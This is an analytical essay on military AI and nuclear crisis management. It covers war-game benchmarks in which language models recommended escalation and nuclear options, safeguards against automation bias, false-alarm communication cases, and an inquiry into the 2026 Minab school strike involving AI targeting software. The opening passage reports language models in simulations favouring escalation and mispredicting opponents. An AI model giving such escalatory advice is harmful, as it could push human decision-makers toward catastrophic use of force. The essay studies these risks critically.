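A sceptic could argue, with good evidence, that all these scores mainly measure how the researchers designed the exercise. A few dozen extra words more than halved Mistral-7B's escalation score. In Rivera and colleagues' supposedly neutral scenario, one nation still had the goal of regaining its historic borders by all available means. Payne's models never chose any of the eight options that involved concessions. But because the rules awarded territory to whichever side escalated further, and some briefings included warnings that backing down would look weak, a skilled human player might not have conceded much either.

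The menus also leave out some possible responses. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the topics, the alternatives that the models gave instead mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. For 70 per cent of these alternatives, at least one of the two reviewers found a match with the model's usual answer, so the menu probably didn't distort the results badly.

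The objection is right about the absolute numbers, because the benchmark does not show that a model would recommend a nuclear threat in 8 or 23 per cent of real crises. It is much weaker as a defence of using the models, because a real staff would also give them goals, options and a deadline. If careful wording can reduce escalation, a staff could also increase it by wording a prompt carelessly. DeepSeek recommended nuclear options 8 percentage points more often when the prompt described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike.

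Having people play the same game as the models would help show whether a result comes from the game or the model, but only Lamparth and colleagues included human players. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier war games in which people tended to be more cautious than the models in their study, but those people played different games.

### Limiting what the advice can do

Changing the settings or instructions can make escalatory advice rarer, but small experiments can't show that it has stopped. Elbaum and Panter saw no nuclear actions in ten games with their best instruction. If the true rate were one game in four, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance of seeing none. Procedures are still useful because they can limit the damage when a model does give bad advice. None of these studies tested such procedures, so the case for them rests on reasoning and on experience with older systems.

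One option is to bar models from recommending force and let them only summarise evidence. This would remove the kind of output that was so inconsistent in the benchmark. The restriction works best if the software has no function for recommending force, since a model might not follow a written instruction. Errors of assessment would remain. Payne's models also had to predict their opponents' next moves, and 6 to 11 per cent of their predictions were far too low. Gemini's reasoning once included the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats were hiding a real strike, but it still predicted only another threat. A summary can also mislead by leaving out a competing explanation, as in the triage trap.

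Another option is for an officer to record a judgement from the direct sensor feeds before seeing the model's answer. This should reduce automation bias and would give the commander two independent opinions. It need not take long, but it requires officers who can still read the sensor data themselves, and they may lose that skill if the model usually does it for them.

Commanders also need a rule for when the officer and the model disagree. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, suggests four questions to ask before acting on an AI-enabled warning:

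- Can others see the response?
- Can it be reversed if the assessment changes?
- Does it create commitments that are hard to undo?
- Does it narrow later options before anyone is confident about what is happening?

Decision-makers can answer these questions without knowing whether the alarm is real. In June 1980, the answers would have supported starting the bombers' engines rather than sending up the Pacific Command's airborne command post, whose takeoff an adversary could more easily have noticed. A missile launch fails all four. RSIS accepts that delay can sometimes be the greater danger, so the questions can't settle every case.

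## Telling the other side and the public

A government that recognises its own false alarm still has to explain it to people who saw only part of what happened. During the American false alarm of November 1979, Soviet officers could not listen to the American conference calls, but American aircraft had taken off, and newspapers reported the incident within two days. Brezhnev complained to Carter two days later.

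The first message after a failure should help the receiver decide what to do next. The sender should say whether an attack is under way, what its own forces are doing, whether anything is still in flight and when more information will follow. The sender can leave the cause for a later message, and often has to. Four months after the November alarm, NORAD still couldn't explain it. If the sender guesses the cause and gets it wrong, the receiver will be less likely to believe the next message.

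Several groups need the message at once: the leaders who could order retaliation, the warning officers who advise them, allies, and any civilians who think they are about to die. It has to arrive before the other side responds, which might happen within minutes, but a note handed to an embassy may take hours to reach a radar station.

### Why a malfunction is hard to prove

A state that has just attacked deliberately also has reason to call the attack a malfunction, because the claim might delay retaliation. Suppose a government thinks that an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose also that states that have had an accident say so 95 per cent of the time, and that attackers make the same claim 90 per cent of the time. Hearing the claim should raise the government's estimate of the probability of an accident only from 50 per cent to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or 51 per cent.

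Now suppose the sender offers to let inspectors examine the weapon. If 60 per cent of states with a real accident would do this but only 5 per cent of attackers, the probability of an accident rises to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.05), or 92 per cent. A refusal to allow inspection lowers it to about 30 per cent. Refusal is weaker evidence than an offer because an innocent state may have secrets to protect. The figures are invented, but they show why a signal has to be one that an attacker would find damaging or impossible to send.

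Halting related operations is probably the quickest convincing signal that a strike was unintended. A deliberate attacker would want to follow up the first strike, so grounding aircraft or switching off launchers gives up a real advantage, and the other side can often see it happen. Sharing tracking data lets the other side compare it with its own radar records. Admitting inspectors is even more convincing, but it takes at least days, so it can't reduce tensions in the first hour.

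Statements alone have a poor record of reassuring rivals. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union's 1982 pledge never to use nuclear weapons first met considerable scepticism. Yet by Podvig's account, Moscow had neither the capability nor a plan for a first strike against American strategic forces. In 2000 the American and Russian governments agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share early-warning data, but it never opened.

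AI makes checking harder because arms control inspectors rely on physical measurements, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Inspectors could measure neutrons, for example, to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system will cause harm. Checking is a little easier after an accident, since inspectors could feed the recorded sensor data back into the model and see whether it made the same mistake. But they would have to trust that the host state had altered neither the data nor the model, and the host state would have to reveal how its weapon picks targets.

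The evidence of a malfunction may also be destroyed. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagines an American drone that mistakes a Chinese air defence radar for a threat and fires first. The clash destroys both machines and their diagnostic logs, so neither government can show what went wrong. Sending the logs home continuously would help, but designers make weapons autonomous partly so that the weapons can operate when communications fail.

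Later in Leys's scenario, an American robot submarine that has lost contact with its commanders sinks a Chinese cruiser during a ceasefire. American officials have to admit that they can't call off the other submarines, and China breaks off the talks. Even a sincere promise to stop is worth little if the side making it can't carry it out, so commanders need a way to recall or disable a weapon before they can offer a halt as proof of good faith.

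An unproven claim of malfunction can still help states avoid a war. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet, and Moscow says its automated targeting may have malfunctioned. Nobody can check this, but the United States doesn't want a war, so it can treat the shootdown as a possible accident and ask for inspections or a withdrawal of the batteries. This only works if the injured side also wants to avoid a war. Leys accepts that leaders may hold the weapon's owner responsible anyway, to protect their own credibility. If the excuse works, it also becomes tempting to use after a deliberate attack, which would make later claims of a real accident harder to believe.

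### Brezhnev's complaint

Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin delivered Brezhnev's oral message on 13 November 1979, four days after the false alarm. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance's report to Carter that day includes the full text. Brezhnev asked what kind of mechanism could allow such an incident and said that errors had to be excluded "not 99 but all 100 per cent", but he did not accuse the United States of planning an attack. He was most troubled by reports that neither Carter nor the defense secretary had heard about the alarm, since the world could then reach the brink of war without American leaders knowing.

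George Vest, an American diplomat, gave Dobrynin a reasonable first answer on the way out, saying that officials were still reviewing the incident and that several mechanisms ensured forces would not deploy by mistake. The written reply took three more weeks.

Officials disagreed about what Brezhnev wanted. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom told Brzezinski that the complaint was the start of a propaganda campaign. The Soviet news agency TASS had just published similar comments, and NATO was due to decide in December whether to base new American missiles in Europe. Odom wanted a sharp reply to preempt the campaign, and Pentagon officials wanted to toughen a milder draft.

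Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet policy, first argued against sending another protest, and Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" in the margin of Odom's memo. Once a reply was under way, Shulman objected to its tone. In a memo of 16 November, he asked whether Americans wouldn't also worry if they learned of a similar Soviet alert that had scrambled a dozen planes. He called the proposed reply "kindergarten stuff" and drafted another, calling Brezhnev's concern understandable and the press reports incomplete, and agreeing that there should be no errors in such matters.

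According to the National Security Archive, Shulman lost the argument partly because Vance approved the combative version by mistake and then did not want to reopen the question. On 4 December a mid-level State Department official gave that version to a diplomat at the Soviet embassy. In it, the United States called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviet government answered that it had not wanted a polemic and that its concern was "profound and natural".

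The United States gave its allies more information, and sooner. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), sent on 28 November, told American diplomats to brief NATO governments on the facts of the alarm. The Pentagon had already given the Dutch some of these facts because their defence ministry expected a question in parliament. This fuller account mistakenly attributed the fighters' takeoff to an earlier alert, which Scott Sagan later found had not occurred.

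Odom may well have been right about the propaganda, but that did not justify a sharp reply. Brezhnev's central claim was correct, because nobody had told Carter about the alarm while it was happening. Shulman's draft would have conceded little that the newspapers had not already printed, and made the complaint less useful to TASS. There is no evidence that the combative reply caused lasting harm, since relations were already poor and Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan later that month for other reasons. But the reply discouraged the kind of question governments should want a nervous rival to ask. Soviet officials asked again anyway after the alarms of June 1980, and the new secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, told Dobrynin that human judgement would prevent a false signal from creating a danger of war.

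### A notice that did not reach the radar crew

In January 1995, Norway gave advance notice of a research rocket launch, but by all indications the rocket still set off an alarm in Russia's early-warning system. Norwegian and American scientists were launching the rocket, a large Black Brant XII, from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. Norway's notice included the areas where debris might fall. On 25 January the rocket flew towards the North Pole, reaching an altitude of about 1,500 kilometres, and came into view of a Russian early-warning radar near Olenegorsk.

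Podvig thinks the most likely explanation is that the radar operators, and perhaps their command centre, never received the notice. The rocket was also much larger than any that scientists had previously launched from the site, so the operators had nothing familiar to compare it with.

The public was also poorly informed. The news agency Interfax reported that Russian defences had shot the missile down, although Russia had no missile defences in the area. It withdrew the story about an hour later. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal that connects Russian leaders to the nuclear command system, to talk to military leaders during the incident. Many accounts therefore treat the launch as one of the times the world came closest to nuclear war.

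Podvig doubts this. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system confirmed that the terminals were active, and there is some evidence, though it is thin, that officials demonstrated the suitcase to Yeltsin only on the following day. Even if he did use it, under the standard procedure he could have sent only the preliminary command, which does not launch anything, and no source reports that he sent it.

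Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards. The sender of a notice can't assume that a foreign ministry or a maritime office will pass it to the people watching the radar. Requiring the warning centre itself to acknowledge the notice before the launch would be a simple safeguard.

### A missile lands in Pakistan

On the evening of 9 March 2022, the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile from northern India. This was a weapons accident, not a failure of an automated warning or targeting system, but India, a nuclear-armed state, still had to explain a launch it did not intend. Pakistan's military said that the missile flew for under seven minutes, more than half of that time in Pakistani airspace, and came down near the town of Mian Channu. The missile carried no warhead, and it damaged property but killed nobody.

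India did not use the hotline between the two armies' directors of military operations to warn Pakistan. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion on 10 March. India's defence ministry acknowledged the launch only on 11 March, two days after it happened. The ministry called the launch deeply regrettable, blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and announced a high-level inquiry.

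A call could hardly have stopped the missile, but it would have reached Pakistani commanders while they were deciding how to respond. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed officials, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile but held back because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong. Prime Minister Imran Khan also said that Pakistan could have responded but chose restraint. Both accounts make Pakistan look good, so they are not strong evidence of how close it came to retaliating. The physical facts did suggest an accident, since a single unarmed missile that hits nothing of military value makes little sense as an attack. If the missile had hit an airliner or a barracks, it would have been much harder to dismiss as an accident.

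Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, which would have been hard to fake and would have let Pakistan check India's account, but India investigated alone. In August 2022 the Indian air force announced that three officers had departed from standard procedures and that the government had dismissed them. The dismissals showed that India took the accident seriously, but they also made its first statement look wrong, because "technical malfunction" had suggested an equipment fault. India would have done better to say within minutes that the launch was unintended and leave the cause to the inquiry.

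### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

Telling the public raises a different problem, because people have no radar of their own to check a warning against. At 8.07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed an alert that warned of an incoming ballistic missile, told people to take shelter and said it was not a drill. No sensor had detected a missile. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and phone networks, found that a supervisor at the state's emergency agency had been running an unannounced drill. The drill's recorded message included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer took it as real and sent the live alert.

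The agency's staff knew about the mistake almost at once, but correcting it took 38 minutes:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8.07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8.09 | The head of the state's forces tells the governor that it is false |
| 8.12 | The agency cancels the alert, which stops further transmission but sends no correction to phones that already have it |
| 8.20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
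| 8.24 | The governor shares the correction |
| 8.45 | The agency sends a correction to phones and broadcasters |

The agency had a ready-made message for an attack but none for a false alarm. Staff had to decide which category of alert a correction belonged to, consult federal officials, and write the text. The governor later said he had not known his Twitter password. Social media helped only people who happened to look, but the false alert had reached everyone with a compatible phone, so the correction needed to be sent the same way.

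Preparing a cancellation message in advance would have taken almost no effort and removed most of the delay. Officials can likewise agree in advance on the wording of a message to another government, such as "this launch was unintended and no others will follow." This is much easier than drafting it in a crisis while several departments argue about tone.

### What states have agreed to tell each other

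Washington and Moscow built most of their arrangements during the Cold War. The hotline, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, gives leaders a channel but does not oblige them to use it. Brezhnev sent his 1979 complaint through his ambassador. Later agreements created actual duties:

| Agreement | Main duty to inform | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | Report at once any accidental or unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation and risk war; report unidentified objects on warning systems, or interference with those systems, if they could lead to war | No expiry date |
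| US–Soviet risk reduction centres, 1987 | Run a centre in each capital to exchange notifications | No expiry date |
| US–Soviet launch notification agreement, 1988 | Give at least 24 hours' notice of every intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile launch, with the date, launch area and impact area | Russia said in 2023 that it would keep observing it |
| New START, 2010 | Exchange data twice a year and report movements of strategic forces | Expired on 5 February 2026 |
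| India–Pakistan nuclear accidents agreement, 2007 | Report at once any nuclear weapons accident that could spread fallout or risk nuclear war | Extended in 2012 and 2017, each time for five years; later status unclear |

The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) explains that earlier agreements covered only some launches. The 1971 agreement, for example, required notice of a planned launch only if the missile would leave national territory in the other side's direction.

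None of these agreements clearly covered the cases above. The November 1979 alarm arguably did not trigger the 1971 duty to report, because the sensors had detected no unidentified object and nobody had interfered with them. The 1988 agreement did not bind Norway or cover research rockets. The 2007 agreement did not clearly apply to the BrahMos, which carried no nuclear weapon. A separate Indian–Pakistani agreement on missile tests covers planned flights of ballistic missiles, not accidental launches of cruise missiles. An agreement written for automated systems would need to define reportable events by what the other side might see or fear, regardless of the weapon or cause.

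New START lapsed after 15 years in force, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Its end removed a regular source of information as well as limits on warheads. Reaching Critical Will's *No more New START* lists the twice-yearly data exchanges and running notifications about strategic forces that ended with the treaty. These helped each side recognise routine activity, which makes unusual movements easier to interpret.

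The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends* reports that the United States and Russia agreed the same day to resume high-level military talks, which had stopped shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. An emergency line for avoiding clashes had stayed open throughout the war. Regular talks matter because an officer will find it easier to explain a malfunction to someone they have spoken with before.

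Efforts to extend launch notification to more countries have met resistance. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other states called on all countries to give at least a day's notice before launching intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and space rockets. Russia's foreign ministry called the appeal untenable, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). Russia can reject a general rule without leaving the 1988 agreement, which binds only Moscow and Washington. Even the proposed rule might not have covered the Norwegian rocket, which was not built to put anything into orbit.

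The United States and China have much less in place for telling each other about accidents. Their defence ministries set up a telephone link in 2008, but China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Chinese officials may see silence as a way to show displeasure. American and Chinese diplomats discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not create a way to report accidents.

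In November 2026, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) cited a report that the three powers were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. Eight days later, their leaders issued a joint declaration promising dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia, China, US to Hold Dialogue on Reducing Nuclear Risks* (2026). The dialogue could produce a channel for reporting failures of military AI, but the promise to hold it does not yet oblige the three states to tell one another about such failures.

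### Whether explanations and apologies calm anyone

People can want to retaliate even when they believe an incident was an accident. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, gave Americans a scenario in which Chinese and American military planes flew dangerously close over the East China Sea. The planes narrowly missed each other in one version and collided by chance in another, killing the American pilot. People who read about the collision preferred a stronger response and would accept higher economic costs, although they did not think worse of China's intentions. A pilot's death in a storm on a routine patrol had no such effect.

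This suggests that showing an event was unintended removes only part of the anger. But both sides in the collision had chosen to fly aggressively, so it was not purely an accident. A missile that malfunctions during maintenance may provoke people less. The same experiment found that an outright attack raised the share of people willing to use force from 40 to 64 per cent, so it is still worth convincing the other side that no attack took place.

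An apology may improve a state's image abroad. Researchers tested this in two survey experiments with nearly 8,000 Americans, in September 2022 and February 2024. Participants imagined that the war in Ukraine had ended and that a new Russian president, taking office in 2030, either apologised for the invasion or did not. In the first experiment, an apology raised the share of participants who viewed a still undemocratic Russia favourably from 24 to 67 per cent. Support for cooperating with Russia rose by 15 to 18 percentage points, depending on whether Russia had become a democracy. The apology did not make Russia look weak, and it improved Russia's image even when Ukraine rejected it, although by less.

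These results apply only partly to accidents. They weaken the common objection that apologising looks feeble, which leaders often raise after an accident too. But the apology was for a deliberate invasion, and much of its effect seemed to come from reassuring people about Russia's future behaviour and moral values. After an accident, the other side mainly wants to know whether the machine will fail again, and they can't learn that from an expression of remorse. Admitting a malfunction might also make a country's weapons look unreliable, which neither experiment tested. The researchers suggest that apologising for lesser offences could make a country look weak, though they did not find that effect here.

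The imaginary apology also differed in timing and audience. It came years after the invasion, from a leader who had not ordered it, and distant onlookers judged it. In March 2022 the most important audience was a small group of Pakistani commanders with a missile ready to fire.

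## Investigating the failure and accepting responsibility

The first explanation of a military failure is often wrong. India initially blamed a technical malfunction for its stray BrahMos missile, but five months later it blamed three officers. When three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, the first reports blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but later press reports suggested that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired the missiles. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* calls it a Kuwaiti friendly-fire incident, which fits either account, but investigators would need to examine a missile battery in the first case and a pilot's actions in the second.

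### What an inquiry has to do

Investigators have to secure the evidence before anyone repairs the system. For older systems, this evidence is mostly radar recordings and radio traffic. The Fogarty inquiry used data tapes preserved from the Vincennes to show that the Iranian airliner was climbing. For an AI-enabled system, investigators also need the software version, its settings, the requests users made, the results on their screens, and a copy of the database as it stood at the time. Unless the database keeps old versions, an analyst who corrects a wrong entry after the failure can destroy the best evidence of what planners saw. A software update can also remove a fault before anyone has reproduced it.

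Investigators then work out what information each person and machine had at each moment. One office may have a fact that never reaches the person making the decision in another. Hindsight makes this harder, because investigators already know which of the many details turned out to matter. Hawley thought the army's board had judged with hindsight when it recommended reprimanding the Patriot director.

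Witnesses are more candid if they don't expect their answers to end their careers. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, accident investigators work to prevent further accidents and leave others to assign blame. The US Air Force often investigates the same crash twice. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate board gathers evidence for publication, legal claims and discipline. This duplicates work, and the public usually gets the less candid of the two reports. But if the Air Force punished witnesses for what they told the safety board, the board would soon get little testimony.

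Investigators should come from outside the command that made the mistake, since otherwise they may be judging their own superiors' orders. Even then, whoever appoints them usually decides what they investigate and sees their findings first. Publishing the report partly remedies this by letting outsiders check the reasoning, and officials can black out real secrets. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, the Pentagon released a redacted report of about 3,000 pages less than seven months later.

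### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on a school day. The school stood on land that had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) says the strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century.

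A UN fact-finding mission interviewed 73 people for a wider report on Iran and studied satellite images, videos and weapon fragments. According to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), an article in the activist outlet YAC News that quotes the mission's report, the first missile struck the school's lower floor. After a brief interval, the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) put the two strikes about 40 minutes apart. A gap that long might have given somebody time to learn of the first strike and stop the second.

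Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to nearly 200. Iranian state media reported 168, and *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) attributed a toll of at least 168 to UN and Iranian officials. Fox News reported Iranian claims of up to 180. The Minab prosecutor later gave a figure of 156, which Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* breaks down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and a few others. The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to Voice of America's Ukrainian service.

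The lower figures are probably more accurate, because they came later and the prosecutor's figure is itemised. An Iranian-American journalist told Fox News in March that only regime sources had confirmed any number, and asked what boys were doing in a girls' school. The point about sources was reasonable at the time, although the UN mission has since cited what it considers credible independent information. The question about boys is weaker, since the prosecutor listed 73 boys and 47 girls, which suggests the school taught both.

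### How a school stayed on the target list

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, in articles the Los Angeles Times also carried. These officials chose what to leak, so their account may be accurate but leave out whatever embarrasses them.

Accounts of the strike on the Minab school describe an accumulation of small failures. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* covers the early failures, and Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes what the site looked like three months before the strike.

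| When | What somebody could have known | What happened to the target record |
|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | Satellite images showed new walls and entrances separating the school from the base | It still described a military site |
| 2018 | An image showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | No change |
| 2019 | An analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote remarks about them | The remarks stayed in a tool with no link to the target database |
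| After 2019 | Staff reviewed the building several more times | Nobody updated it |
| December 2025 | An image showed people outside the walled-off school | Targeting staff reportedly used images about seven years old |
| February 2026 | The school was operating openly | The site entered the targeting software as an IRGC facility |

Old imagery can't be the whole explanation. Pictures taken seven years before the strike would date from about 2019, when the walls and playground were already there. Somebody who examined them for signs of civilian use might well have recognised a school. But the target record listed the site as military, and people checking a list tend to look for what it describes.

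The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. GAO had criticised its "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020, and its replacement is years behind schedule. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American intelligence staff needed more than a year to update the database's entries for several thousand targets there.

American doctrine also includes an optional step, target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the first day of a war would be "unthinkable". US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, vetted targets before the war, but the school stayed on the list.

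Time was short because the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff once took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting software, let them do much of that work in minutes. They could have used some of the time saved to check the targets. If analysts had recent pictures, spending ten minutes re-examining each of 1,000 targets would have taken only about 170 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people.

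Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that all the top commanders Hegseth polled in 2025 had advised keeping the programme. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because officials had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not compulsory. The officials could not say whether a review would have saved the school, but it would have had a better chance than most checks, because mapping the civilians around a target is the check most directly aimed at this kind of mistake.

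The last reported failure involved Maven itself. Some Centcom staff expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials did not know why the staff expected this.

### An inquiry still waiting for publication

By early March a preliminary review had found that American forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon had not accepted responsibility, though ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) presented the finding that way. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation by a general from outside Centcom and promised to share the truth once the Pentagon had it.

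The investigator, an Air Force general, submitted the report in April, and Centcom then began reviewing it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon had also delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the main report would stay private until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Officially, the investigation was still going on. The Pentagon had apparently published nothing by early December, more than nine months after the strike.

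A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon decides when the report is complete, however, so it could still delay handing it over.

Appointing an outsider was the right decision, but it did not make the investigation fully independent. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, ordered the investigation, and the report went back to his command for review. Two of the reported causes, the demand for speed and the staff cuts, came from officials above Cooper. A general whom Cooper appointed could hardly judge decisions by the defense secretary or the president.

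Disclosure doesn't guarantee a good inquiry either. On 1 March, an Iranian drone that American radar had missed killed six soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Army gave the families a report of nearly 400 pages, which concluded that it had made "every effort" to protect the troops. According to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), that conclusion conflicts with some of the report's own sworn statements, and the readable parts offer little guidance on preventing another such attack. A survivor has called for an independent investigation, and CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that several relatives were frustrated by the lack of accountability. Unlike the families in Minab, these families could at least compare the Army's conclusion with its evidence.

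### How far AI was to blame

The officials who described the Pentagon inquiry listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, which is a criticism of the staff. Nothing published so far shows that Maven misread an image or turned a school into a target by itself. The missiles apparently flew where planners had aimed them, and the UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. Maven did play a part, because the site was entered with its old label and then appeared among the recommended first-day targets, but a paper list drawn from the same database would have had the same label.

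If the officials are right, the Centcom staff made an error of omission, a less familiar form of automation bias. They seem to have trusted a warning function that Maven didn't have, whereas a Patriot crew trusted a classification that was on its screen. Users of a system that can't warn them can easily mistake the absence of a warning for approval.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), law professor Rebecca Crootof argues against blaming the technology. She thinks that inadequate data probably led to the strike and that the Pentagon had abandoned the practices designed to prevent such mistakes. She accepts that AI can make old errors happen faster and more often. But the American military had also made fatal misidentifications with much less AI, including a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians.

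Palantir says that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often come to understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it. Palantir employees work inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, so the company may have had some opportunity to notice the misunderstanding. It has since added a function that looks for inaccuracies and for reasons to disqualify a target, which shows that such a check was feasible but not that Palantir had promised one.

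The UN mission gives a somewhat different account. It found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This could be compatible with the stale record, since a report about a commander at "the IRGC facility" would have seemed more credible to someone whose database showed the whole site as military. But it could also mean that the planners had a new reason to attack, and that the old database entry mattered less than the leaks suggest. The unpublished report could presumably settle this.

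The same event can support several accounts because the expected number of mistaken strikes is the number of targets, times the share with wrong data, times the share of those errors that reviewers miss. Suppose a command used to strike 300 targets on the first day of a war, 1 per cent of its entries were wrong, and reviewers missed 20 per cent of the errors. It should expect 300 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.6 mistaken strikes. If AI raises the number of targets to 1,000 and staff cuts raise the share of missed errors to 50 per cent, the expected number rises to 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5.

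In these invented figures, the total rises by 4.4, but AI's share of that increase depends on which change is counted first. If AI comes first, it raises the total from 0.6 to 2, adding 1.4, or about a third of the increase. If the staff cuts come first, they raise the total to 1.5, and AI then adds 3.5, or about four-fifths. If every entry had been correct, the total would have been zero with or without AI and the cuts. People who blame the data, the cuts or the software can all truthfully say that fixing their chosen cause would have reduced the risk.

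The stale record is the best supported of these accounts, because anyone can compare satellite images with the American description of the site. The evidence that staff misunderstood Maven comes from anonymous officials, and nobody has shown that the people who thought Maven had a warning function were the ones who handled this target.

### Who is responsible

The UN mission reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object, and that its failure to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was a military target was reckless, not just negligent. According to DT Next's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission's report is not binding but could support later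 cases in international courts.

The American government rejected the report. A White House spokesperson dismissed the Human Rights Council, which created the mission, as a source of "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. President Donald Trump had at first suggested Iran was to blame. He said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. American officials have repeated that the United States does not target civilians. This is a poor answer to the mission, which accused the United States of recklessness, not of killing children deliberately.

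The mission's evidence is weakest on what the Americans knew. It asked the United States for information and meetings in June and got no answer, so it had to infer recklessness from what the Americans failed to do. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the leaked account is correct, the analyst's 2019 remarks never reached a commander, which makes it less likely that whoever approved the strike knew about this school. But the Pentagon had known for years that its database was unreliable, and it still ordered a very large attack at short notice. The charge of recklessness is therefore stronger against the institution than against any individual whose role is publicly known.

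This makes criminal law difficult to apply. Under American doctrine, commanders are responsible for deciding to strike and for telling military targets from civilian ones. International law can also hold commanders criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to act. But in a long chain, an analyst may know about the playground, a database manager may know that the records are old, and a commander may know that time is short, while perhaps none of them knows enough to be guilty of a crime.

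A state can be responsible without a guilty individual if its forces break an international rule. Crootof warns that a state owes nothing for an accident that breaks no rule, and that neither American nor international law gives civilians a remedy for accidental harm. Minab may be different, because the mission also found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, which would be a breach even if no one acted recklessly. Finding a court is harder, because neither Iran nor the United States has joined the International Criminal Court, and a claim between the two states would need some other basis for jurisdiction.

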